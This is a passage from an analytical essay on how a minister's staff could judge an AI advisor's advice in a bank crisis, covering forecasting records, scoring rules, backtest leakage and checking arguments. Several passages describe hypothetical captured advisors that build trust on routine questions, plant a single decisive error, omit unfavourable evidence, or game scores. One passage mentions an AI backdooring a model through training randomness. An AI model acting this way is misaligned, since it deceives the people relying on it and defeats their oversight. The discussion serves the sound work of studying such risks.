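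Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected in *Not So Fast* that the human forecasts all date from 2024. The institute uses a statistical adjustment to compare them with newer AI forecasts, and it acknowledges that this becomes less reliable over time. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the answer, but the objection is fair. In April it also cited the superforecasters' lead on market questions, 80.3 to 75.8 for the nearest AI, but Cassi's system overtook them within three months.

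The market questions are also a weak measure of skill because forecasters can see the market's price, so a system can do well by copying it. A minister seeking advice would rarely have a market price to copy. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis, found that none of the 527 forecasters tested, including the superforecasters' median and Cassi's system, had clearly beaten the price after correcting for the number tested.

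The forecasting platform Metaculus runs a contest in which ten professional forecasters and AI bots answer the same new questions, which avoids the outdated human baseline. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that a team of the ten best bots trailed the professionals by an average of 0.26 points per question, down from 20.03 points in the second quarter of 2025. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot, compared with nine in the spring.

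A gap of 0.26 points does not prove equality. In the spring contest, the bots trailed by 1.25 points on 99 shared questions, and Metaculus reported a 95 percent confidence interval from 4.87 points behind to 2.37 points ahead. Even a well-run contest with about a hundred questions cannot rule out a real difference in either direction.

Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, wrote in 2025 that language models could not compete with the best people on social and political questions. He changed his mind in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026). He credits the models' speed more than their judgment. In half an hour, a model can do research that would take him a week, such as reading Ethiopian election results in Amharic. This speed should help a minister who has eleven hours, but it may help less with a new kind of bank run, which has few past cases to look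 up.

### The hurricane record

Hurricane forecasting is close to the ideal case for a track record. Forecasters issue new predictions every few hours, these can soon be checked against what the storms did, and the US National Hurricane Center publishes official forecasts for the same storms. *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026), by Michael Lowry, hurricane specialist at the television station Local 10, compares Google DeepMind's AI model with the official forecasts through September 6. James Franklin, a former branch chief at the center, calculated the scores, so the evidence did not come from the model's maker.

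DeepMind's model predicted storm tracks better than the center did, by as much as 30 percent five days ahead, and it also did better at most lead times the year before. Its intensity forecasts were only about as good as the center's. An official deciding whether to evacuate a coast could reasonably give great weight to the model's track forecasts without understanding how it produces them.

The same record shows how narrow such trust should be. An AI model from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts predicted hurricane tracks about as well as DeepMind's in 2025, but its intensity forecasts were worse than simple historical averages. Someone who trusted its intensity forecasts because its track forecasts were good would have badly underestimated how strong hurricanes would become. The ministry could make the same mistake if it trusted its advisor on bank runs because of its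 excellent interest rate forecasts.

Average accuracy can also hide problems that matter to a decision-maker. As Hurricane Lowell approached Hawaii, DeepMind's model had the smallest track errors overall, but its forecasts jumped from one run to the next. The center shifted its forecast gradually, and Franklin thought the center had settled on the right track sooner. The center accepts some loss of accuracy for steadier forecasts because officials can't reverse an evacuation order every six hours.

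### From short-term to long-term questions

Many of a leader's questions take years to resolve. The ministry will know by Friday whether the guarantee prevents a run, but it may not know for a decade whether the guarantee encourages banks to take reckless risks, and by then it will have replaced the advisor several times.

Skill on short-term questions may not carry over to long-term ones. Models and people can forecast next month's inflation largely from past data, while a ten-year forecast depends more on unprecedented changes. The Forecasting Research Institute checked 38 near-term questions from a tournament on long-term risks to humanity. Superforecasters and subject experts did about equally well and clearly beat educated members of the public, but both groups underestimated progress in AI. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, notes that the best AI forecasters share this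 weakness. In the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5 percent chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a famous set of mathematics problems, that year, and AI did solve one. A single surprise at 5 percent proves little, but Alexander describes similar underestimates every year.

Lukas Finnveden, a researcher who writes about using AI to improve human reasoning, has proposed using medium-term forecasts to test whether methods that work on questions with quick answers still work when the answers take longer. A ministry could develop its methods on questions that resolve within three months, stop changing them, and then score them on questions that resolve in one, two and three years. If accuracy falls slowly as the horizon grows, the ministry has some reason to trust a five-year forecast. If the methods are no better than historical averages at two years,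 it should ignore the advisor's ten-year forecasts, even if the reasoning looks impressive.

This is one of the few ways to get evidence about long-term judgment without waiting for long-term outcomes. But the test takes three years to run, and the ministry would still have to extrapolate from three years to ten. It would also have to keep the original model, or show that its successor performs the same way on the questions that have resolved.

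### What a perfect routine record leaves open

All of this concerns competence, and a captured advisor may be perfectly competent. Suppose that 5 percent of the advisors on the market are captured, and that they behave perfectly on routine questions in order to gain trust. The minister's advisor has just answered 1,000 routine questions correctly. Let r be the probability that a loyal advisor would produce this record. Captured advisors behave identically on these questions, so they would produce it with the same probability. By Bayes' rule, the chance that this advisor is captured is

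(0.05 × r) / (0.05 × r + 0.95 × r) = 0.05.

The r cancels out, so the chance of capture is still 5 percent after 1,000 correct answers or a million.

A long track record is better evidence of an advisor's competence than of its loyalty. If 5 percent of advisors were instead incompetent and got each answer right 90 percent of the time, while the rest never erred, 50 correct answers in a row would cut the chance of incompetence to less than 0.03 percent. The minister may therefore have good reason to trust the advisor's skill, and mistakenly trust its loyalty as well.

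The example assumes that captured advisors never give themselves away on routine questions. If they did so once in a thousand questions, a clean record of 1,000 answers would reduce the chance of capture to about 2 percent. A careless attempt at capture might well leave such traces. But a maker that wanted to influence one large decision would have good reason not to slant the small ones.

The staff would learn more from questions that a captured advisor would have reason to slant, such as whether to fine its maker or rescue a bank where its maker keeps cash. If captured advisors slanted half of these answers in ways the staff could recognize, finding no slant in ten answers would reduce the chance of capture from 5 percent to about 0.005 percent. But an advisor that would slant its advice only on a decision as large as the unlimited guarantee would pass this test too. To rule that out, the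 minister would need evidence other than its answers, such as an examination of how its maker trained it.

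## Predictions about choices, when only one choice is made

If the minister issues the guarantee and the week passes without a run, that is poor evidence that the guarantee was needed, though officials may credit the advisor with saving the banks.

Suppose a second advisor had predicted that the panic would fade by itself, and had put the chance of a run at 10 percent with or without the guarantee. Both advisors gave a quiet week a 90 percent chance if the minister issued the guarantee, so the quiet week isn't evidence for one over the other. Yet they disagree about whether the guarantee was worth issuing. By the first advisor's estimates, it cut the risk of a run from 70 percent to 10 percent, while by the second's it left the state liable for the banks' losses without reducing the risk at all.

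A longer record doesn't solve this if the minister always follows the advice. The ministry would see what happens without a guarantee only in crises where the advisor said one was unnecessary, so the advisor's warnings about the other crises would remain untested.

The minister may also have asked about the wrong outcomes. *Decision-Relevant Predictions* (2026) gives the example of someone deciding whether to install a software update. Combining "meets target" and "exceeds target" into one outcome would not change the decision, but combining minor and major failures could. A minister who asks only about runs makes this mistake, because "no run" covers both a guarantee that succeeds cheaply and one that ruins the state. If the minister refuses the guarantee, nobody will find out what it would have cost.

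### How a score can reward bad advice

Scoring only the chosen option can also give the advisor a reason to lie, as Othman and Sandholm showed in 2010. Suppose option A succeeds with probability 0.6 and option B with probability 0.1. The minister picks the option with the higher forecast, and the advisor receives a Brier penalty (the squared gap between forecast and outcome) on that option alone.

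If the advisor is honest, the minister takes A, and the advisor's expected penalty is 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24. If the advisor reports 0.05 for A and the honest 0.1 for B, the minister takes B, and the expected penalty is 0.1 × 0.9² + 0.9 × 0.1² = 0.09. The advisor is never penalized for the lie about A, because nobody tries A. The lie cuts the advisor's expected penalty by more than half and the minister's chance of success from 60 percent to 10 percent.

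This happens because the Brier score rewards predictability, and a near-certain failure is as predictable as a near-certain success. Othman and Sandholm proved that every scoring rule that treats success and failure alike has this problem if the decision-maker always takes the option with the best forecast.

In the bank case, the incentive happens to favor good advice because the guarantee has the more predictable result, with an expected penalty of 0.09 compared with 0.21 for doing nothing. But if the advisor were 97 percent sure of a run without the guarantee, its expected penalty for doing nothing would be only 0.03, and it would score better by talking the minister out of the guarantee.

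A developer who trained a model on such scores could accidentally produce a misaligned advisor. Using the scores only to choose between advisors could have a similar effect, because a ministry would tend to keep the ones that steered it toward predictable results.

Rewarding advisors for improving on an earlier forecast has the same flaw. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) describes a company choosing between solar and wind energy. The current forecast gives solar a two-thirds chance of making a profit and wind two-fifths. A new expert agrees about wind but thinks solar's chance is only one-third. If the expert reports both estimates honestly, the company picks wind, and the expert earns nothing because the wind forecast hasn't improved. If the expert falsely claims that wind is hopeless, the company picks solar, and the expert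 collects a reward for correcting the solar forecast.

### Random choices and payment by results

Chen and colleagues solve this by giving every option some chance of being chosen and dividing the score by that chance. Suppose the minister takes the option with the better forecast 90 percent of the time and the other one 10 percent of the time. An honest advisor's expected penalty is then 0.9 × (0.24 / 0.9) for A plus 0.1 × (0.09 / 0.1) for B, or 0.33 in total. Reporting 0.05 for A now raises the total to 0.63. Steering the minister away from A no longer helps, because the advisor is penalized for the false forecast less often but proportionally more each time.

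They compare this to an overworked teaching assistant who grades only one question on each exam. Students will prepare for every question if each has some chance of being graded and the ones less likely to be graded count for more when they are.

The drawback is that the minister must sometimes take the option that looks worse. In this example, the chance of success falls from 60 percent to 55. The minister could reduce the chance of taking the worse option to one in a thousand, but the ministry would then multiply the penalty by 1,000 whenever that option came up, and one unlucky result could outweigh years of good forecasts. It is also hard to imagine a minister drawing lots over whether to let the banks fail. Chen and colleagues concede that such a commitment is "possibly noncredible", and an advisor that expected the minister to ignore an unwelcome draw would have the same reason to lie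 as before.

The minister could instead reward the advisor for the result. If the advisor earns one point whenever the chosen option succeeds, it expects 0.6 points for recommending A and 0.1 for recommending B, so it recommends A. Oesterheld and Conitzer's *Decision Scoring Rules* shows that every scheme that rewards both the best recommendation and an honest forecast of its result amounts to giving or selling the advisor shares in the project.

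Such a scheme limits what the minister can learn. It can reward the advisor for honestly reporting how good the recommended option is on average, but not for reporting anything else about it, such as a small risk of bankrupting the state. An extra reward for predicting such details would again favor options with predictable results. In Oesterheld and Conitzer's example, the best option is equally likely to lead to any of several outcomes, while a bad option is certain to lead to one. With four outcomes, and a version of the Brier score where higher is better, the advisor expects to score 0.25 for recommending the best option and 1 for recommending the bad one.

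Payment by results also requires the ministry to measure the right results, and counting quiet weeks is not enough. Designing the payment is even harder if the advisor is captured, because its maker already has a stake in the decision. Craig Boutilier's *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) proposes compensating experts for whatever they lose when the principal makes a choice they dislike, so that they no longer care which choice it is. But the minister would have to know about the stake to compensate for it. Boutilier also assumes that the decision does not affect the event being forecast, whereas the guarantee is meant to prevent a run.

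*Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) proposes scoring two advisors against each other. Each advisor's score depends on how much better it does than its rival, and the minister uses the more favorable of their two forecasts for each option. If one advisor understates A's prospects while the other is honest, the minister still takes A and the dishonest advisor loses. If both understate them, either could win by telling the truth. So the minister can take the best option every time if the advisors are equally well informed and do not collude. But the forecasts for the other options remain unscored, so neither advisor gains by getting the 70 percent figure right.

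### Forecasts that change what they predict

A forecast can also affect events directly. If savers hear that a run is likely, some will withdraw their money, which makes a run likelier. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, give the example of a newspaper whose AI publishes the probability of a run on a bank. In their example, publishing a forecast p makes the actual probability

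f(p) = p − 1.5 × (p − 0.1) × (p − 0.6) × (p − 0.9).

If the newspaper publishes 30 percent, the actual probability becomes about 25 percent, so the forecast is wrong as soon as readers see it. Only forecasts of 10, 60 and 90 percent remain accurate after publication. An honest forecaster could publish any of these three, and the bank's survival may depend on which one the forecaster picks.

The Brier score is a poor guide here. Forecasts of 10 percent and 90 percent both have an expected penalty of 0.09, so the score doesn't favor calm over a likely run. Worse, a dishonest forecast gets a lower penalty than either. If the newspaper publishes 100 percent, the actual probability of a run becomes 94.6 percent and the expected penalty is 0.054, the lowest possible under this formula. An AI trained to minimize its penalty would learn to announce that a run is certain, which would nearly always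 cause one.

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that this problem is general. Under fairly mild assumptions, the forecast with the best expected score is almost never honest. For yes-or-no questions, special scoring rules can bring the best-scoring forecast as close to honest as the principal likes, if there is a limit on how strongly forecasts affect events. These rules are impractical, though, because they would be like paying an expert millions of dollars for accuracy when the probability is near two-thirds and a few cents when it is near one-half. With three or more outcomes, no scoring rule can guarantee arbitrarily accurate forecasts.

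A better approach is to change how the model learns by repeatedly adjusting its forecast toward the probability that the previous forecast produced, without rewarding the model for influencing that probability. In the newspaper example, a model that started at 30 percent would drift down to 10, and one that started at 75 would drift up to 90. Both final forecasts would match the probabilities they produced, but the starting point would determine whether the bank was likely to survive.

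*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) notes that McCarthy's 1956 work on scoring explicitly assumed that neither the forecaster nor the client could influence the event. This assumption fails for the finance ministry in two ways, since a leaked forecast could start a run and the guarantee could stop one. Keeping the forecast confidential solves only the first problem.

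### Pilots and indicators named in advance

For smaller decisions, a ministry can run a pilot and observe both options at once. Suppose the advisor predicts that reminder calls will cut the share of small lenders filing their accounts late from 30 percent to 15. The ministry could pick 100 of 200 lenders at random, call only those and compare the two groups. This is much like Chen and colleagues' random choice, but the stakes are low enough for a minister to accept it. If the advisor is right, the pilot would probably show that the calls help. But the margin of error would be about 11 percentage points either way, so the pilot could not distinguish a 15-point drop from an 8-point one.

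A deposit guarantee is a bad candidate for a pilot. If the state guaranteed deposits at only half the banks, savers would move their money out of the others, and the pilot could cause a run.

The minister could instead test the advisor on events that the decision cannot affect. *Beyond Self-Resolution* (2026) lists scoring forecasts of outcomes from before the decision as one of the known remedies for the scoring problem. On Sunday evening, for example, the advisor could privately forecast how much money savers will withdraw online by 2 a.m., before the minister announces anything. An ordinary score works for this forecast and would show whether the advisor understands how fast the panic is growing, but not whether it knows what a guarantee would do.

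Some facts that come out later also don't depend on the decision. The minister's choice cannot change whether the banks were solvent on Sunday, which examiners could establish over the following months. *Beyond Self-Resolution* describes a score that uses such facts to value a recommendation whether or not the decision-maker followed it. The ministry could write down on Sunday how much a guarantee would be worth if the banks were solvent and how much it would cost if they were not, then grade the advice once the examiners had finished.

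The minister can also split the decision into stages, for instance by guaranteeing deposits now and deciding in a month whether to rescue the banks or close them. Before the first stage, the advisor should name the early signs that would support its diagnosis, and say how likely each would be if the diagnosis were right and if it were wrong. It has to do this in advance because it could find some evidence of success in almost any month's data. Suppose it says that examiners have an 80 percent chance of finding few bad loans in a sample if the banks are solvent, and a 20 percent chance if they are not. If those figures are sound, finding few bad loans would multiply the odds of solvency by four. Savers putting their money back would be a much weaker sign, because a credible guarantee would lead them to do so even if the banks were insolvent.

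### Tests on past decisions

Past crises could provide many more test cases if the staff could stop the advisor from using its memory of how they ended. Telling it to ignore later events doesn't work reliably because, according to *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026), language models cannot reliably tell what they learned from after a given date. The paper instead breaks the model's reasoning into separate claims and checks when each one became known.

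*Fake Date Tests* (2026) checks whether a model obeys the instruction in economic forecasting. The test changes the supposed date of the forecast but keeps the economic data and the information cutoff the same. If the forecasts change, the model is using something other than the data it was given.

Even the choice of questions can reveal the answers. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of asking whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100. A model can infer that the answer is no from the test's date, 2025, and the fact that the question has already been settled, because she would not have turned 100 until 2026. A ministry that took its cases from a history of banking crises would make a similar mistake, since every bank on the list would have got into trouble.

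Date-restricted searches can also leak information about later events. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" with results restricted to before December 2018, pages about the Wuhan Institute of Virology featured prominently, probably because the search engine's rankings reflected what people wanted to read after the pandemic began.

A common check for leaks is whether a model does better on events before its training cutoff than on later ones. In *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, Zhang and Stadie (2026) applied a version of this check to five leading models, using only questions that were settled after their cutoffs. Four failed, even though they could not have memorized any answers. Models legitimately have more information about events close to their cutoff, which produces the same pattern as a leak.

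Even a small leak can improve a model's score substantially. Suppose that, without the leak, a model would have given a 40 percent chance to a bank run that did happen, for a Brier penalty of 0.36. If a vague memory of the run moves its forecast halfway to the truth, to 70 percent, the penalty falls by three-quarters, to 0.09. Zhang and Stadie's model of leakage also implies that the gain is largest for outcomes that surprised people and were covered heavily in the training data, as most famous bank failures were.

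Zhang and Stadie propose two better checks. First, the staff could look for a sudden jump in errors at the advisor's training cutoff. This would suggest a leak, because real skill should change gradually over time while memorized answers stop at the cutoff. Second, the staff could compare the advisor with a similar model whose cutoff came before the events in question. Using such checks, they found no significant leakage at the cutoffs they tested in five models that had looked suspicious, so past cases can still be useful.

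Another solution is to train models only on older data. *DatedGPT* (2026) describes a series of models with yearly cutoffs from 2013 to 2024. In its financial forecasting test, access to later data gave a statistically significant advantage. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (He, Lv and colleagues, 2025) applies the same principle to chat models and treats their accuracy as a lower bound on how accurately a model could forecast without leaks.

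In the most ambitious attempt, *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) went back much further and trained a model on English texts from before 1931. Some later material got past their filters. When they asked who was president of the United States in 1936, the model named Franklin D. Roosevelt and listed New Deal laws. It also did worse on standard tests than an otherwise identical model trained on the modern web, even after they removed questions that would have made no sense in 1930.

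These models are far weaker than the minister's advisor. The ministry could use them to find out which methods of questioning and checking a model work on past crises, but it would learn little about the advisor from their scores. To test the advisor directly, the staff could disguise the cases. *Lookahead Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method in which a language model repeatedly removes identifying details from a text. The staff could use this method to remove names and dates from an account of an old banking crisis, although the advisor might still recognize the bank from an unusual balance sheet, and removing too much would leave the advisor with little to analyze.

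Even a test with no leaks can score forecasts only for the option that a government took. Ireland guaranteed its main banks overnight in September 2008, so the staff could compare the advisor's forecast with what followed, but they could not score its forecast of what would have happened if Ireland had refused. They could also test the advisor on countries that issued no guarantee. Good forecasts for both groups of countries would make the advisor's 10 and 70 percent more believable. But if governments nearly always issue guarantees in the worst panics, there will be hardly any severe panics without a guarantee on record to test the advisor on, and the 70 percent is a forecast about that kind of case.

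## Checking the parts of an argument

The staff can also test tonight's advice itself, one piece at a time. They cannot follow the whole argument for the guarantee, but checking an answer sometimes takes far less work than finding it.

### Answers that are hard to find and easy to check

Wei uses Sudoku as an example in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*. Solving a puzzle takes many attempts, but anyone can check a finished grid by looking for repeated digits. Cook (2024), in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, gives a more extreme case, in which someone multiplies two 1,000-digit prime numbers and asks another person to work out the primes from the product. Finding the primes is practically impossible, but checking a proposed answer takes a split second.

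Mathematicians can now check proofs this way with Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can read. A small program called the kernel rejects a Lean proof if any step doesn't follow from earlier ones by a fixed rule. In November 2026, Mowshowitz (2026) noted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* the announcement of a Lean proof by Anthropic's model Claude of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. If the kernel accepts such a proof, a reader who trusts the kernel doesn't have to trust Claude or understand the proof. But someone must still confirm that the statement in Lean means what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis, because the kernel would also accept a valid proof of a slightly different statement.

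A formal proof would help the finance minister only a little. It could confirm the arithmetic comparing the guarantee's cost with the harm of a run, but not the advisor's claim that the guarantee cuts the chance of a run by 60 percentage points.

Some claims about the past are just as easy to check. In 2000 the US standards agency NIST published a set of elliptic curves, which are equations that software uses to create digital signatures. A fixed procedure derived each curve from a 20-byte "seed". The National Security Agency (NSA) had supplied the seeds without explanation (Anthropic, *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins*, 2026), and some people suspected that it had chosen seeds that produced secretly weak curves. The suspicion was reasonable, since the NSA did put a backdoor in a different standard, according to *Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves* (Cook, 2026).

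The best available story about the NIST elliptic curve seeds was that an NSA employee had made them from a joke about two colleagues deserving a raise. Faridi (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s Claude AI Resolves Decades-Old Mystery Of NIST Elliptic Curve Seeds* that in October 2026 an Anthropic employee asked an internal version of Claude where the seeds came from, without mentioning this story. In under 30 minutes, the model found that they came from an ordinary random number generator that someone had started from the computer's clock.

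Filippo Valsorda, a cryptographer who had offered a bounty for the answer, confirmed it with his own code and published the results in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed* (2026). If the generator starts from 01:52:34 UTC on August 16, 1997, and a program tries its output 20 bytes at a time, the 1,842nd try is the seed of P-256, one of the published curves. The match cannot be luck, because a 20-byte seed has 2¹⁶⁰ possible values, and 8,000 tries from every second of 1997 and 1998 would produce only about 2³⁹ candidates. This check shows that the answer is right regardless of how Claude found it or what Anthropic gained by announcing it.

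Whether the curves are safe is a separate question that takes more argument. Valsorda found about twice as many valid seeds as NIST published and cannot explain why the others are missing. He calculates that even if the NSA chose freely among all the seconds in those two years, and among the first 16 usable candidates from each second, it had only about a billion options. The technique that had worried some cryptographers needed about a trillion times as many options. If more than one curve in a billion had a secret weakness, the NSA could still have found a weak curve, but cryptographers have studied these curves for 25 years without finding any such weakness.

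### Taking the bank advice apart

The advice on the bank guarantee also mixes claims the staff can confirm with claims they can't. Suppose the two-page summary contains the five claims below.

| Claim | Type | Check | What remains unchecked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Savers are withdrawing 0.2 billion an hour | Cited fact | Open the payment records | Whether the records are complete |
| The bank has 5 billion in cash, so it will run out in 25 hours | Calculation | Divide 5 by 0.2 | Whether withdrawals will continue at this pace |
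| Savers are leaving because they fear for uninsured deposits, so a guarantee would stop them | Causal claim | See whether fully insured savers are leaving too | Whether savers would believe the guarantee |
| A general run has a 70 percent chance without the guarantee and 10 percent with it | Forecast | Score the advisor's earlier forecasts, and see whether related forecasts fit together | Whether these two figures are right |
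| Preventing a run is worth the cost to taxpayers | Value judgment | None, because the minister has to decide | Whether the minister's priorities are the right ones |

Checking the causal claim can refute it but can't confirm it. If fully insured savers are leaving just as fast as the others, fear for uninsured money can't be the main cause, and the guarantee may not stop them. If only large depositors are leaving, the advisor may be right. But large depositors are mostly businesses, and a rumor that the bank is about to block business payments would produce the same pattern.

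The staff can't check the value judgment, but they can find out how much the recommendation depends on it. They can ask the advisor how it weighed taxpayers' losses against savers' losses, then vary the weights and see when the recommendation changes. If it changes only under weights the minister finds absurd, the minister can stop worrying about this part of the advice.

The reasoning behind the summary might have 2,000 steps, too many to check before the banks open. The staff could check 60 of them, chosen at random after the advisor has committed to its text. If 5 percent of the steps are wrong and the staff can recognize a wrong step, they have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one. But if only one step is wrong, their chance of finding it is 3 percent. Random checks can therefore expose a careless advisor, but they will rarely catch one that has planted a single error in the decisive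 step. Debate between AI systems is partly an attempt to solve this problem by giving an opposing system a reason to point to that step.

### How true statements can mislead

An advisor can also mislead the minister without saying anything false. Suppose the advisor writes in the summary that the bank owns 12 billion in bonds, that savers have withdrawn 3 billion, and that guarantees ended six earlier panics within a week. The staff confirm all three claims but don't learn that the bank has already pledged 10 billion of the bonds to other lenders, or that four of the six governments later spent years paying for the banks' losses.

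Selective evidence can be very persuasive even if each item is weak. Suppose there are 20 independent signs of the bank's condition. Ten of them are 1.5 times as likely if the bank is solvent, and the other ten are 1.5 times as likely if it is insolvent. Together they leave the odds unchanged. If the advisor reports only the ten favorable signs, a minister who takes them at face value will multiply the odds of solvency by 1.5¹⁰, or about 58.

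The staff can make omissions easier to catch by asking for complete lists. The advisor can truthfully say that guarantees ended six panics while leaving out a seventh case where one failed. But if the staff ask for every deposit guarantee since 1990 and what it eventually cost, that omission makes the answer false, and one economic historian could notice. This works only for information the staff know to ask for. They would have to suspect that the bank had pledged its bonds before they thought to ask for a list of its pledges.

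### The dispute over whether checking is easier

AI safety researchers disagree about how often checking work is easier than producing it. The question matters because some of them hope to have AI systems do safety research while people check the results. Jan Leike, who led this kind of work at OpenAI, defended the plan in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022), calling it a "very general principle" that evaluation is easier than generation. People who could never build a smartphone can tell which of two is better, and employers judge their staff's work in much less time than the staff spend doing it.

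Leike's evidence from peer review is the most relevant to policy advice, since research has no answer key. Writing a paper for NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, takes more than 1,000 hours, and its reviewers spend about 12 hours on it in total. Yet separate committees agreed 77 percent of the time on whether to accept a paper. But committees that each accepted a quarter of the papers at random would agree 62.5 percent of the time, and two committees can also agree because they share prejudices.

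Paul Christiano, who helped invent AI debate, defends the principle on different grounds. He argues that a checker doesn't need to be able to judge every possible answer, because a client can send back anything too obscure to check and ask for a clearer version. He also notes that a security hole in software is usually easy to confirm once somebody else has found it, even though it is very hard to tell whether one exists. In the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike makes a similar point about bugs and suggests having a second model flag them.

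John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, thinks the principle seems general only because people take their examples from problems with easily checked answers. Computer scientists often cite NP, which is by definition the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly. In other cases, producing an answer is easier than checking one. For example, anyone can write a program that eventually stops, but no method can tell for every program whether it will. Wentworth also argues that checking is likely to be harder against an opponent, because the checker's method must work for every possible answer and the opponent can search for one that fools it.

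Leike concedes part of this, giving the example of a malicious AI that plants a backdoor in a new model by manipulating only the random numbers used in training. A reviewer who didn't know this was possible would approve the code. He also leaves open how much easier checking is when the reviewer can't get feedback from the real world, for instance when running the code would be dangerous. The minister can't get this feedback either, since issuing the guarantee to see what happens would defeat the purpose of checking the advice.

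Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about superhuman AI since the early 2000s, is more pessimistic. He argues that people can't foresee all the consequences of a plan made by a system much smarter than they are, and that a more capable system is better at exploiting a faulty checker. Suppose the minister's staff catch 95 percent of bad arguments. If the advisor produces 100 bad arguments and can predict which ones the staff would miss, it will have about five to choose from.

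Christiano and Leike are convincing about errors that somebody has pointed out. But the minister needs to know that the advice contains no serious errors, and Wentworth and Yudkowsky have the better argument on this. Sending obscure steps back for a clearer version, as Christiano suggests, would improve the advisor's facts and calculations. It would help less with a forecast of how frightened savers will behave, because a clearer version may not exist.

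### Open-ended judgment

Some evidence on the dispute comes from research proposals, which people must judge before the results are known. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had ten AI safety researchers score proposals written by an AI model, discuss their disagreements in pairs and revise their scores. The test used 92 pairs of proposals in which a researcher was strongly confident and scored one proposal at least two points higher than the other on a five-point scale. The best AI model, Claude Fable 5, chose the researcher's favorite 60 percent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 percent for other researchers.

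The human figure comes from the clearest cases. Baig and colleagues found that before discussion, experienced researchers comparing proposals in their own field agreed with each other on only 53 percent of pairs, hardly better than chance. Agreement rose to 68 percent among confident judgments made after discussion. A minister's staff would be judging a field they know less well than these researchers know theirs.

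The models' scores have a margin of error of about 10 points either way, so even Fable 5 may have been only slightly better than chance. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol scored near chance, although they were among the best models on general tests of AI agents. Some mistakes had little to do with research. For example, swapping the order of two proposals changed the models' stated probabilities by up to 25 points.

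A commenter on *TASTE* objected that the test was unfair to both the researchers and the models, because the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal and the models could not search the web. A more serious problem with using such tests on superhuman advisors is that the benchmark measures agreement with researchers, so a model with better judgment would lose points whenever it was right and they were wrong.

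A model may be better at producing ideas than at choosing among them. *rTaste* (2026) had AI agents read a new research paper, propose five inexpensive experiments, predict the results and pick the one they thought was best. Their predictions were more accurate than a simple base rate, but the paper found no evidence that their pick was better than the first experiment they had proposed. If the minister's advisor lists five sensible responses to the panic, its choice among them may deserve much less trust than the list.

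### Consistency checks

The staff can test forecasts before anything happens by asking related questions and seeing whether the answers fit together. Suppose an advisor says that war has a probability of 0.2 with sanctions and 0.1 without them. If s is the probability of sanctions, the overall probability of war is

0.2 × s + 0.1 × (1 − s) = 0.1 + 0.1 × s.

The overall probability must lie between 0.1 and 0.2. If the advisor puts it at 0.25, at least one of its figures is wrong, and the staff can see this without knowing anything about the countries involved. If the advisor gives 0.17 instead, that implies a 70 percent chance of sanctions, which the staff can check against another copy's estimate. They should put each question to a fresh copy, because a copy that saw all the questions together could adjust its answers to match.

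The formula also depends on what "with sanctions" means. It works if the phrase means "if we learn that the government has imposed sanctions", but it can fail if the phrase means "if someone forced the government to impose them", because the situations in which governments choose sanctions tend to differ from those in which they don't.

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr proposed consistency checks in 2023 for AI systems whose answers people can't grade. They found that a chess engine gave opposite evaluations of some equivalent positions, and that GPT-4 predicted sports records would get worse in some years, which is impossible. Another model, acting as a judge, granted a defendant bail only after the researchers added a felony to the defendant's criminal record. The chess engine could still beat any human player, so failing a consistency check doesn't prove that an advisor is worse than the people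 it would replace.

In later work, Paleka and other colleagues measured inconsistency by how much money a bettor could make from it without risk. Suppose a forecaster gives each of two candidates a 60 percent chance of winning an election that only one can win. Betting against both at those odds costs 40 cents per bet, or 80 cents in total. At least one bet will pay a dollar, so the bettor is certain to make at least 20 cents. The researchers found that language models with more consistent forecasts also tended to have better Brier scores once the outcomes were known. The minister can therefore use consistency as an early hint of accuracy, which would otherwise take months to measure.

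Consistency is only a hint that forecasts are correct, because they can fit together and still be wrong. If the failing bank has falsified its accounts and the advisor believes them, the advisor will consistently but wrongly forecast that the bank is probably solvent, that taxpayers probably won't have to cover losses, and that the guarantee will probably cost almost nothing. A captured advisor could do the same thing on purpose by choosing one false premise and working out its other answers from it.

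## Second opinions from other AI systems

If the advisor started from a false premise, a second advisor might not share it. The minister could ask systems from several companies the same question. If they all recommend the guarantee, the value of their agreement depends on how often they are all wrong at once.

### Three advisors that are each right 90 percent of the time

Suppose three advisors each answer 90 percent of yes-or-no questions about banks correctly, and the minister follows the majority. If their errors are independent, all three are right with probability 0.9³ = 0.729 and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 0.243. The majority is therefore right 97.2 percent of the time, and all three are wrong 0.1 percent of the time.

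Now suppose that the three systems share a single verdict in 60 percent of cases, perhaps because they all rely on the same falsified accounts, and judge independently in the rest. The majority is then right with probability 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.972, or 92.9 percent. All three are wrong with probability 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.001, or about 6 percent.

| | One advisor | Three independent advisors | Three that share a verdict in 60% of cases |
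|---|---|---|---|
| Majority is right | 90% | 97.2% | 92.9% |
| All are wrong | 10% | 0.1% | 6.0% |
| All agree | – | 73% | 89% |
| A unanimous verdict is wrong | – | 0.14% | 6.8% |

Shared verdicts make unanimity more common and less informative. The minister can't tell from one unanimous answer which kind of panel gave it.

### When a follower's agreement counts

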